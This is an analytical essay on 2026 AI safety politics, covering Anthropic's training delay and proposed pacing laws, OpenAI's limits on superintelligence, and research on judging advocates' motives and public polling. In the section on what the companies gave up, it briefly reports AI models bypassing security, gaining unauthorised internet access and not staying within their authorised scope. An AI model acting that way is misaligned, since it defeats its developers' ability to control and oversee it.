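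Antitrust law was an obstacle to the second of Amodei's steps. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that he asked for a waiver so that competing laboratories could discuss joint limits. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". However, *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, says the legal risk is real, because a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement among competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing exemptions for joint research would only partly protect the companies. Companies that sincerely want to coordinate therefore have a reason to request a waiver, but companies that wanted to form a cartel would need the same one.

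Amodei's main reply to these objections was to call in November for laws that would also apply to Anthropic, including compulsory tests by government agencies or organisations they license. Companies would then have less say over who tests them. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, objected that Amodei discussed aligning AI at length but not aligning the officials who would control it. He also expected large companies to write the rules and shut others out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Courts and legislators can restrain a bad regulator, but Amodei would need to explain how they could act quickly enough.

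### Anthropic's delay and the laws it wanted

In the second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. He said the company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the decision. He added that Anthropic would wait longer if it had not made enough progress by January. He called six weeks a substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

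Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. It was now moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. The company had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

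In the most unusual measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency extend it. He compares the wait to the control rods that keep a nuclear reaction from running away.

Suppose the rule makes researchers wait *w* days before using a new model that makes research *s* times as fast as the old one. During the wait, they do *w* days of work with the old model, which would have taken *w*/*s* days with the new one. The rule therefore delays research by *w* − *w*/*s* days, or *w*(1 − 1/*s*). If the new model doubles the speed of research, a 14-day wait delays research by seven days, and a wait of 60 to 90 days delays it by 30 to 45. If the new model makes research ten times as fast,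 a 14-day wait delays it by almost 13 days. The rule has most effect when self-improvement is fastest, which is what Amodei wants from a control rod. But the delay can never exceed the wait, so Anthropic's version would slow each generation by two weeks at most.

Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says* notes that Anthropic's own wait is much shorter than the one Amodei recommends for everybody. Amodei called Anthropic's wait an experiment and said the company might lengthen it. A company acting alone has a reason to choose a shorter wait, since its rivals may not wait at all. That would also explain why he wants a law.

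The law he outlined has five parts. Companies would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Agencies or licensed testers would examine the model, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if the danger was unacceptable. Companies would have to admit embedded evaluators and observe the waiting period. Finally, companies could not train or deploy models above certain capability levels unless safety and security had improved to match.

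Amodei also opposed using a federal law to override most state laws on AI safety. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he wanted the federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling". He did not want companies to escape lawsuits for careless harm merely because they had obeyed the safety law. These positions fit poorly with the charge of regulatory capture, because a company that only wanted protection would usually prefer a single set of rules that shielded it from lawsuits.

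On 2 December Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, strongly agreed with Amodei about state law and liability. He was less convinced by the essay's basic assumption that careful work can make the risks very small, which he thought Amodei had asserted more than argued. A few extra months for security and testing could prevent a disaster if Amodei is right, but they would leave the main problem unsolved if nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. Mowshowitz also thought Anthropic's effort to set a good example requires it to stay near the front, which pushes other companies to race faster.

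### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

Hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, and argued that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if people could no longer understand it. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. To pass each limit, a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards, starting with proof that people could still monitor what the model was doing.

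To set the limits, OpenAI suggested using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* words that actually come next, its perplexity is

(1/*p*₁ × 1/*p*₂ × … × 1/*p*ₙ)^(1/*n*).

If a model gives one word a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8, its perplexity is the square root of 2 × 8, which is 4. On average, its predictions are as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity.

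Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a measure for a joint agreement. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore respect the limit and still make its model much more capable. OpenAI promised to publish its own figures despite their commercial sensitivity, but outsiders cannot verify them because they come from its internal code.

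*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the plan as an agreement among AI laboratories. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies complied or what would happen to those that did not. Altman called the plan a high-level idea whose details would "matter a lot", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). He also said the position did not come naturally to him, because he loved technological acceleration.

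OpenAI had a competitive reason to choose the theme of human control. Lotz notes that Axios had just reported that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. Amodei rejected the idea and disputed the report. But Altman and Brockman's argument also follows from OpenAI's experience that autumn, when its agents got past restrictions the company had set.

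### What the companies gave up and what they kept

Sacks had asked the companies to slow down voluntarily, and both did to some extent. Some of their other actions in 2026 fit the opposite account of their motives.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Main cost or benefit to the company | Bearing on sincerity |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause without adequate safeguards | Freedom to keep developing when rivals were close | Counts against it |
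| February to June | Anthropic held back Claude Mythos | Part of a lead of several months, by Amodei's account | Counts for it |
| August | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks | Lost time | Counts for it weakly, after the Hugging Face attack |
| September | OpenAI paused work on its most capable models, then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Lost time and a planned October release | Counts for it, but release carried legal risks |
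| 19 November | Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq | $81 billion raised | Fits either account |
| November to January | Anthropic delayed pre-training | At least six weeks | Counts for it, if the delay was real |

In February, Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had abandoned its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This was a serious retreat, because a promise to pause matters most when pausing would set the company back. Anthropic could answer, as it often had, that if it paused, a less careful company would take its place.

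The November delay shows that Anthropic could slow down briefly without an agreement, even with rivals close behind, but it does not restore the old promise. Amodei wrote that the company would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely, but outsiders can't check what its leaders believe.

OpenAI's pauses mostly followed failures. In August, after the Hugging Face attack, it stopped training intended to prepare its latest models for release, and its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. In September, one of its models bypassed security measures and gained unauthorised internet access. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost". On 28 September, news broke that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests,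 WSJ reports* (2026) says the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

A company that cared only about money might also withhold a model that could attack other people's computers, because the victims might sue. Shelving the model is therefore better evidence that OpenAI can stop a release than that its reasons are unselfish. But OpenAI stopped training as well as releasing, and it complained that it could not tell whether its rivals were following comparable standards.

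The newsletter Tech Trenches, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, makes the best case against giving Anthropic much credit for its delay. Nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see when pre-training starts, and the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The newsletter also reports that Anthropic had disclosed the delay as a risk to investors in its stock market filing on 26 October. A false statement there could bring legal penalties, so the newsletter accepts that the company did postpone something.

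Anthropic also kept selling new products. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. During the delay, the company was still studying major improvements to its algorithms, though it wanted to assess their safety before using them in training. Google, whose Hassabis had also endorsed pacing, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Amodei had said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, so none of this broke a promise. But Anthropic gave up much less by delaying than it would have in a general halt.

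The listing gave Anthropic a reason to manage its reputation. Some readers had called the September essay marketing for the share sale, which became the largest on record. Warning that a product may be disastrous is a risky way to sell shares, but investors may also take the warning as a sign that the product is powerful. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares rose 15.9%, to $106.45, on the day of the second essay. The rise does not show that investors welcomed the delay, because they could already have read about it in October, and index funds had to buy the shares that day because a major index provider was adding them. Shareholders did have a reason to approve of some of the work, since better security for the weights protects Anthropic's most valuable property.

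### Who gains under three designs

Whether a slowdown would serve its advocates, as critics allege, depends on the kind of slowdown they want. An agreed freeze, compulsory testing and a delay by one company would benefit different people.

Suppose the leading companies each spend $10 billion a year on new models, mainly to keep up with one another. If they all agree to spend half as much, each saves $5 billion a year and none has to lose customers to the others, but customers wait longer for better models. Antitrust law exists partly to prevent agreements like this.

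Whether a freeze also protects the leaders from smaller rivals depends on its terms. If everyone develops at half speed, a six-month lead becomes a one-year lead, because a follower needs twice as long to reach the leader's present level. If only the leaders stop at a fixed level, a follower six months behind catches up in six months, so the freeze preserves the leaders' ranking among themselves but not their lead over everyone else. Sacks and Gurley's charge is therefore strongest against an agreement that slows followers as much as leaders.

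Mandatory testing would affect the leading companies first, because their models would be the first to become dangerous in any new way. Regulators could block a product a company had spent billions on. Large companies would still bear the fixed costs more easily, as they do under SB 53, but exempting weaker models would spare most small companies. Developers of open models might lose more, since their models would have to be safe even after users had removed the safeguards.

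A delay by one company mainly helps its competitors. If Anthropic was three months ahead, a six-week delay halved its lead. In return it might gain a better reputation, recruits who care about safety, and more secure weights. *Il Foglio* suggests a further benefit, which economists call raising rivals' costs. A company accepts a restriction, then persuades the state to impose it on competitors for whom it is more expensive. Amodei asked for Anthropic's measures to become law. But the waiting period he wants is at least four times as long as Anthropic's own, so the law would raise Anthropic's costs too.

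| Design | Who gains most | Who loses most | Fit with the charge of self-interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A freeze agreed among leading companies | The companies that agree, which spend less and keep their ranking | Customers, and followers if the agreement binds them | Strong |
| Testing required by law of every capable model | The public, if the tests work, and testing firms; large companies to a lesser extent | Companies with unsafe models, and developers of powerful open models | Moderate, depending on the threshold and who chooses the testers |
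| A delay by one company alone | Its competitors | The company that delays | Weak, unless a law later burdens its rivals more |

The charge of self-interest fits the agreed freeze best, so it is a reasonable objection to the second step of Amodei's September plan, especially if companies set the limits among themselves. It is weaker against his November proposals, which rely on law and would let regulators stop Anthropic's own models, and weakest against the delay. Of the two plans published on 30 November, OpenAI's is closer to the design critics feared, because it relies on agreement among developers and names no outside enforcer. But companies still below a limit could catch up while the leaders waited for the limit to rise.

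## What research says about judging motives

Philosophers have worked out when it is reasonable to doubt a claim because of the speaker's motives, and psychologists have tested how people judge motives.

### When a speaker's motive is relevant

An argument is equally strong whoever makes it. When Mark Zuckerberg argues that several powerful AI systems would keep one another in check, readers can test his reasoning without knowing how Meta makes money. Testimony is different because the listener has to take someone's word for a fact. When Anthropic announced that it had postponed training its next model, outsiders could not see the original schedule, so they had to decide how far to trust the company, and its interests were relevant to that decision.

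The philosopher Douglas Walton, who wrote *Ad Hominem Arguments* (1998), held that attacks on a speaker are sometimes reasonable. A lawyer may ask who is paying a witness to an accident, because the jury cannot see the accident for itself. Such an attack becomes a fallacy when someone treats it as proof that the speaker's claim is false. At most, it is a reason to give the speaker's word less weight.

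Walton also separated two charges that people often run together. A charge of bias alleges that the speaker stands to gain. A charge of inconsistency alleges that the speaker's conduct conflicts with the advice, as when a parent who smokes tells a child not to. The parent may be a hypocrite and still be right about cigarettes. (Walton kept the word "circumstantial" for charges of inconsistency, though many writers use it for both.)

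*Artificial Guarantees* is a list of alleged inconsistencies compiled by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI. It contrasts Dario Amodei's warning that AI could cause large-scale destruction within one to three years with Anthropic's lobbying against parts of California's SB 1047. If the comparison is fair, it is a reason to doubt Anthropic's promises about its own behaviour, but not the warning, because whether the warning is true doesn't depend on Anthropic's position on the bill.

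An advocate's interests can matter even when listeners can check every reason given, because the advocate can choose true reasons and leave out those on the other side. A company that sells closed models might describe real attacks carried out with open models and never mention that defenders used open models too. Someone who knows what the company sells can guess what is missing, but still has to look for it.

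### How much an accusation of self-interest persuades

*The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, *PLOS ONE*, 2018) reports two experiments comparing criticism of scientists with criticism of their evidence. The participants were 439 American college students in the first and 199 American adults in the second. Each person read 24 scientific claims, half of them fillers to disguise the study's purpose. Of the other 12, six stood alone and six came with a sentence criticising the research, the researcher or both.

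The claims were invented or obscure, so that few participants would already have an opinion. In one, a Dr Martinez claimed that a chemical in a foot powder reduced the risk of some cancers. Some participants then read that his study had no control group, and others read that he had been a paid consultant to the manufacturer for more than eight years. Participants rated their attitude to the truth of each claim from 1 (strongly favour) to 6 (strongly oppose). The table shows how far each criticism moved the average rating towards opposition, compared with the claim presented alone.

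| Criticism | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a flaw | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The researcher fabricated data in this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The researcher fabricated data in an earlier study | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The researcher had a conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| The researcher's university had low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Other researchers considered the researcher sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

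The differences among the first four rows were not statistically significant, and the last two criticisms had no clear effect. Mentioning a conflict of interest did about as much damage as pointing out a flaw in the study, although Barnes and colleagues had expected criticism of the evidence to persuade people more. The weak effect of the last two criticisms suggests that an accuser gains more by calling an opponent self-interested than incompetent.

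These results apply best to people who are new to the AI debate and see a company's warning next to the remark that regulation would help its business. Such a remark might reduce belief in the warning as much as a real mistake in the company's evidence would. But the participants read each criticism as an established fact, with no reply from the scientist. In disputes about AI, the accuser is often a rival with interests of its own, and many listeners have already taken a side. Dr Martinez had also produced the evidence himself, so participants had good reason to care who paid him. They would have less reason to care who paid for an argument that anyone can check.

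### How opponents explain each other's behaviour

People also tend to judge the motives of their own side more kindly. Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014), in *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, asked 285 American Democrats and Republicans why one of the parties engages in conflict with the other. Half rated their own party's motives and half rated the opposing party's. On a scale from 1 to 7, those rating their own party said it was motivated more by love of its members (4.47) than by hatred of its opponents (3.63). Those rating the opposing party said it was motivated more by hatred (4.56) than by love (3.53).

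Israelis and Palestinians showed the same pattern when the researchers asked about support for bombing and rocket attacks, though Palestinians rated the two motives almost equally for their own side. In another survey of 498 Israelis, those who saw Palestinians as driven more by hatred than by love were less willing to negotiate. The correlation was modest (−0.23), and the survey could not show which attitude caused the other.

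In the last of the five studies, some of 331 Democrats and Republicans were offered money for judging the other party accurately. Those offered money rated the other party's hatred lower (4.35, compared with 5.27 without the offer) and its love higher (4.70, compared with 3.89). The offer also made them somewhat more optimistic about reaching an agreement, but had no significant effect on their willingness to negotiate. People can evidently describe their opponents more kindly when they have a reason to try, although some may have guessed which answer the researchers would count as correct.

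Applying this to AI takes some care. Waytz and colleagues asked about love and hatred, while people in the AI dispute usually accuse each other of wanting money or power. Financial interests leave records, so an accuser can sometimes prove that one exists. Political parties are also older and more clearly defined than the camps in the AI debate, where someone like Vitalik Buterin can favour both open models and a slowdown. In addition, only 19% of the first study's participants leaned Republican.

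The research is most useful as a check on one's own judgement. In the 2026 elections, both networks funded by the AI industry ran advertisements that did not mention AI. Agreeing with one network is not a good enough reason to call its advertisements sensible campaigning and the other's deceit.

Hughes and Stewart (2025) surveyed Republicans and Democrats for *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias* and found that people who felt more threatened rated the other party more negatively but did not rate their own party differently. Many people in the AI dispute feel threatened, some by superintelligence and others by the prospect of a few companies or officials controlling it. If the finding applies to them, those who think the most is at stake will judge their opponents' motives most harshly.

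### What a costly act can show

Actions can be better evidence of intentions than words. Political scientists have studied this mainly in relations between states, because a government planning an attack may make the same promises of peace as one that intends to keep them. The paper *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* notes that war can result when states have no believable way to signal their intentions.

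*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's research centre CSET, applies the theory to AI. It defines costly signals as "statements or actions for which the sender will pay a price" if the sender backs down, and distinguishes four kinds by when the sender pays and whether the sender can recover the cost.

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | An example from CSET | A possible example from the AI dispute |
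|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks a public commitment | A public promise to test models | Anthropic's pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Large investments in testing facilities | Dan Hendrycks giving up his stake in Gray Swan |
| Installment costs | In the future, for as long as it keeps the commitment | Continuing verification of AI systems | Permanent access for outside evaluators |
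| Reducible costs | At the start, but it may recover them | Work on models whose reasoning people can interpret | Better security for model weights, which also protects a company's property |

A commitment constrains a company only if someone will penalize the company for breaking it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and any damage to its reputation did not stop investors from buying $81 billion of its shares that November.

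Imbrie, Daniels and Toner also discuss an earlier decision by Anthropic to hold back its Claude chatbot until another company had released a comparable product. They took this as a sign that Anthropic was willing to avoid the rush and corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to encourage. Amodei later gave a similar account, according to NDTV, saying that Anthropic had an early version of Claude before ChatGPT appeared in 2022 but held it back to avoid starting an arms race, and so lost its chance to lead the market. But what the decision shows about Anthropic's motives depends on how much the company expected to lose at the time. In 2022 nobody knew how popular chatbots would become, so Anthropic probably expected to give up less than it did.

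Toner was on OpenAI's board when she co-wrote the report, and the *New York Times* reported that Sam Altman objected to its treatment of his company. Her position gave her no obvious reason to praise a competitor, which counts in favour of her sincerity. Whether she was right about Claude depends on what Anthropic knew and gave up.

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) examines how hard it would be to send a convincing signal without doing what it implies. Anthropic's training delay would have been fairly easy to fake in a blog post but much riskier to fake in a stock market filing. The paper also examines how incentives change a signal's meaning over time. If the public praises companies for delays, companies will have a reason to present ordinary technical delays as acts of conscience.

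### Researchers who gave up or risked their shares

Employees can send costly signals too. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence. The company's exit documents allowed it to cancel the shares of departing employees who would not promise to stop criticising it. Kokotajlo refused to sign, even though his shares, according to the *New York Times*, were worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. After the news site Vox revealed the practice in May, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's shares, and he kept his.

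Kokotajlo did not lose the fortune he risked, but his refusal is still strong evidence of sincerity because he expected to lose it when he made the decision. He also gained the freedom to criticise OpenAI, which would be of little use to someone with no serious criticism to make.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote in his announcement that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that he had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and that employees must stay for six months before they own any of their shares. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up" the company's valuation.

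That is true of Anthropic, but Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI. Their value might rise if his warning made AI look powerful, or fall if it led governments to restrict AI, so his financial interest is hard to determine. He also gained an audience. Forlini (2026) counted more than 150 million views of his post within two days. But he could hardly have planned on this. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that others had given much the same warning and attracted far less attention.

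Coxon's credibility matters because part of his warning is testimony about what AI researchers tell one another in private, which outsiders cannot hear. He is more credible because he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, which a person inventing a scandal would be unlikely to concede. But his sincerity is much better evidence of what he and his colleagues believe than of whether AI will kill everyone. Forlini objected that Coxon had not explained what the public should do about the danger, and no personal sacrifice could answer that objection.

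Resignations are also a poor guide to what most employees think. Someone who leaves in protest may make the news, but few people announce that they are staying because they are satisfied. Some who stay may be keeping quiet to protect their shares.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. Let *p* be the probability that a company is sincere, as judged before it acts. Let *a* be the probability that a sincere company would act in this way, and *b* the probability that an insincere one would. After the act, the probability that the company is sincere is

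*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

Suppose, for illustration, that an observer starts with even odds, so that *p* is 0.5. The company then calls for rules that would also help its business. A sincere company would do this with probability 0.8 and an insincere one with probability 0.7. The estimate rises only slightly, to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.35), or 0.53, because both kinds of company would probably have made the same appeal.

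The company then accepts a costly delay while its rivals carry on. Even a sincere company might decline to do this, so the observer gives the delay a probability of 0.3 if the company is sincere and 0.05 if it is not. The estimate rises from 0.53 to 0.87. How far it moves depends on the ratio of *a* to *b*, which is 6 for the delay and about 1.14 for the appeal.

If the delay did the company little harm, accepting it is weaker evidence of sincerity. Both a sincere and an insincere company would have been more likely to accept such a delay, but the likelihood rises by a larger proportion for the insincere one.

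| The delay | Probability if sincere | Probability if insincere | Estimate of sincerity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| Moderately costly | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Cheap | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

Outsiders often don't know which row applies. Suppose the observer thinks the delay was equally likely to be costly or cheap, whatever the company's motives. The average probability of delaying is then 0.45 for a sincere company and 0.275 for an insincere one, and the estimate is 0.65. This is closer to the cheap case than the costly one because companies accept cheap delays more often, so a delay that happened is more likely to have been cheap. Publishing the original schedule and the cost of missing it would therefore help a sincere company.

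On the same numbers, a company's refusal to slow down unilaterally reveals little about its motives. A sincere company would refuse with probability 0.7 and an insincere one with probability 0.95, so a refusal would lower the estimated probability that the company is sincere only from 0.53 to 0.46. Observers would therefore have learned little about the motives of OpenAI and Anthropic if the two companies had ignored David Sacks's dare to slow down voluntarily. Someone who thought nearly every sincere company would slow down unilaterally could draw a stronger conclusion from a refusal.

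Counting a company's ten speeches in favor of the same law as ten separate pieces of evidence would also distort the calculation, because a company that has given the first speech will probably give the rest whatever its motives.

A larger problem is that a company's motives can be mixed. Many executives may fear AI and also want to win the race to build it. Suppose the observer adds a third kind of company, with mixed motives, and starts by considering all three kinds equally likely. A mixed company makes the appeal with probability 0.8 and accepts the costly delay with probability 0.2. After seeing a company do both, the observer should think it 55% likely to be sincere, 37% likely to be mixed and 8% likely to be insincere. The observer can nearly rule out that the company cares only about money, but still has a large doubt about what it will do when safety becomes more expensive. A company's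 motives can also change when its leaders or shareholders do.

### What the two sides disagree about

Accusing opponents of bad motives suggests that they would agree if everyone were honest. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines the reasons that people who disagree about AI risk give for their positions. The study, whose first version appeared in 2025, covers 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast released between April 2018 and March 2026. Language models extracted 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects from the transcripts, along with their supporting premises, and filled in premises that speakers had left unstated.

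The researchers then paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones by different people. The conclusions contradicted each other in 7,526 of 9,182 pairs (82%). For these pairs, the researchers used the models to look for root disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else.

| What the speakers disagreed about | Example | Share of root disagreements about existential risk |
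|---|---|---|
| Causes | Whether good AI systems could limit the damage done by bad ones | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | Whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety work to keep up | 25.7% |
| Present or past facts | Whether the history of countermeasures applies to this danger | 19.0% |
| Values | Whether an outcome is good or bad | 11.1% |

Most of the rest concerned definitions. If facts include causes and forecasts, about 85% of the root disagreements were factual. If facts include only claims about the present and past, 19.0% of the disagreements were factual, although such claims made up 38.6% of the premises. The examples in the first three rows come from Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently. Both consider human extinction unacceptable.

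These results don't show that motives are unimportant. Koçak and colleagues explicitly make no claims about why people argue as they do, and the podcast, unlike the interviews with signatories of the 2023 pause letter, was not a study of people's reasons for taking a public position. Self-interest could affect which forecast someone believes, and forecasts leave more room for this than facts that anyone can look up. An investor in AI may sincerely believe optimistic predictions because their career depends on them, and a safety researcher may believe pessimistic ones for the same reason.

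The study does show that opponents have plenty to argue about besides motives. Researchers can investigate whether stronger models resist control, and forecasters can record predictions and compare them with what happens. Exposing an advocate's hidden motive would not answer those questions.

The results may not apply to politicians or the public, because the study covered only guests on one podcast. It also compared arguments about how large the danger is, not about open weights or a pause. The models that sorted the arguments included Claude and GPT-4.1, whose makers, Anthropic and OpenAI, are parties to the dispute. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and found nothing invented, which is good evidence that the extraction was reliable but weaker evidence that the models classified the disagreements correctly.

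### What the public says it wants

Several participants claim public support, and the Statement on Superintelligence makes such support a condition for lifting its proposed ban. Polls in the United States show wide support for caution, but support for a particular policy depends heavily on the question asked.

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for that ban and paid for its own poll in 2025. Its report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), gives the main results. Gallup ran another survey that year with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with America's technological competition with China. The AI Policy Institute, a research and polling organisation, published *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) and sponsored the poll in it. The table paraphrases the questions except where it uses quotation marks.

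| Sponsor | Date and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project | 2025, US adults | Should the government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or put speed first even if that means fewer rules? | 80% for rules, 9% for speed |
| Future of Life Institute | September–October 2025, 2,000 US adults | Should there be an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe? | 64% in favour |
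| Future of Life Institute | The same poll | When, if ever, should superhuman AI be developed? | 64% said never, or not until it is safe and controllable |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2026, 1,007 likely US voters | A ban on systems more powerful than today's, or no regulation? | 63% for the ban, 17% for no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute | The same poll | A ban on more powerful systems, or mandatory safety and security standards? | 21% for the ban, 66% for standards |
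| AI Policy Institute | The same poll | Agree or disagree that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it? | 82% agreed, 8% disagreed |

In the AI Policy Institute's poll, support for a ban fell by 42 percentage points when the alternative changed from no regulation to mandatory standards. A campaigner could cite the first result to claim most voters want a ban, and a company could cite the second to claim most voters reject one. Together, the results suggest that most voters want binding rules and would accept a ban if the only alternative was no regulation.

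The wording may have raised support for the standards option, which mentioned preventing biological weapons and keeping AI under human control. The option of no regulation made users responsible for any illegal activity, and few advocates of open development would describe their own position that way. The last question in the table offered no competing policy, and people tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when nobody mentions its drawbacks. Gallup did mention slower development as a drawback and still found 80% support for rules, but it did not ask about a pause.

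The Future of Life Institute's 64% figure on superhuman AI combines two groups. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% of the public thought nobody should ever develop it, which leaves about 34% who wanted to wait until it was safe. The first group's view is closer to Stop AI's permanent ban, and the second group's is closer to the conditional ban that the institute supports.

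In September 2026, Common Dreams reported that more than two-thirds of voters agreed with a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause AI development until safeguards were in place and ban superintelligence completely. Because the proposal combines two measures, this result does not show how many voters would support each one.

None of these questions is about whether developers should publish their models' weights. The closest evidence is a March 2025 YouGov survey, cited by the Future of Life Institute, in which 74% of American adults were concerned that AI could concentrate power in technology companies. Zuckerberg would address that concern by distributing models widely, and Amodei by regulating the companies. The survey does not show which approach people prefer.

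Trust in AI companies is low. The Future of Life Institute cites a Pew Research Center survey from April 2025 in which 59% of adults had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. A survey by Gallup and Bentley University (Gallup, 2026) found that attitudes to AI had cooled after two years of improvement, and that young adults in particular had become more sceptical of how businesses use it. In the Future of Life Institute's own poll, 69% of people named sources such as university and nonprofit AI researchers and international bodies among those they would trust most for guidance on AI safety.

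Low confidence in companies may reflect doubts about their competence or the technology itself rather than suspicion of their motives. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans whom they would want to read a medical scan if AI had proved more accurate than people. Only 3% chose AI alone, while 81% wanted both AI and a human.

Trust in researchers may not be secure either. A University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey of 2,519 adults, conducted in October 2025, found that 48.6% considered AI very or extremely risky for society. Opinions about AI did not divide sharply by party, but Democrats and Republicans differed over whether scientists keep the public's interests in mind. If researchers become the main people warning about AI, that party difference could spread to opinions about AI's danger.
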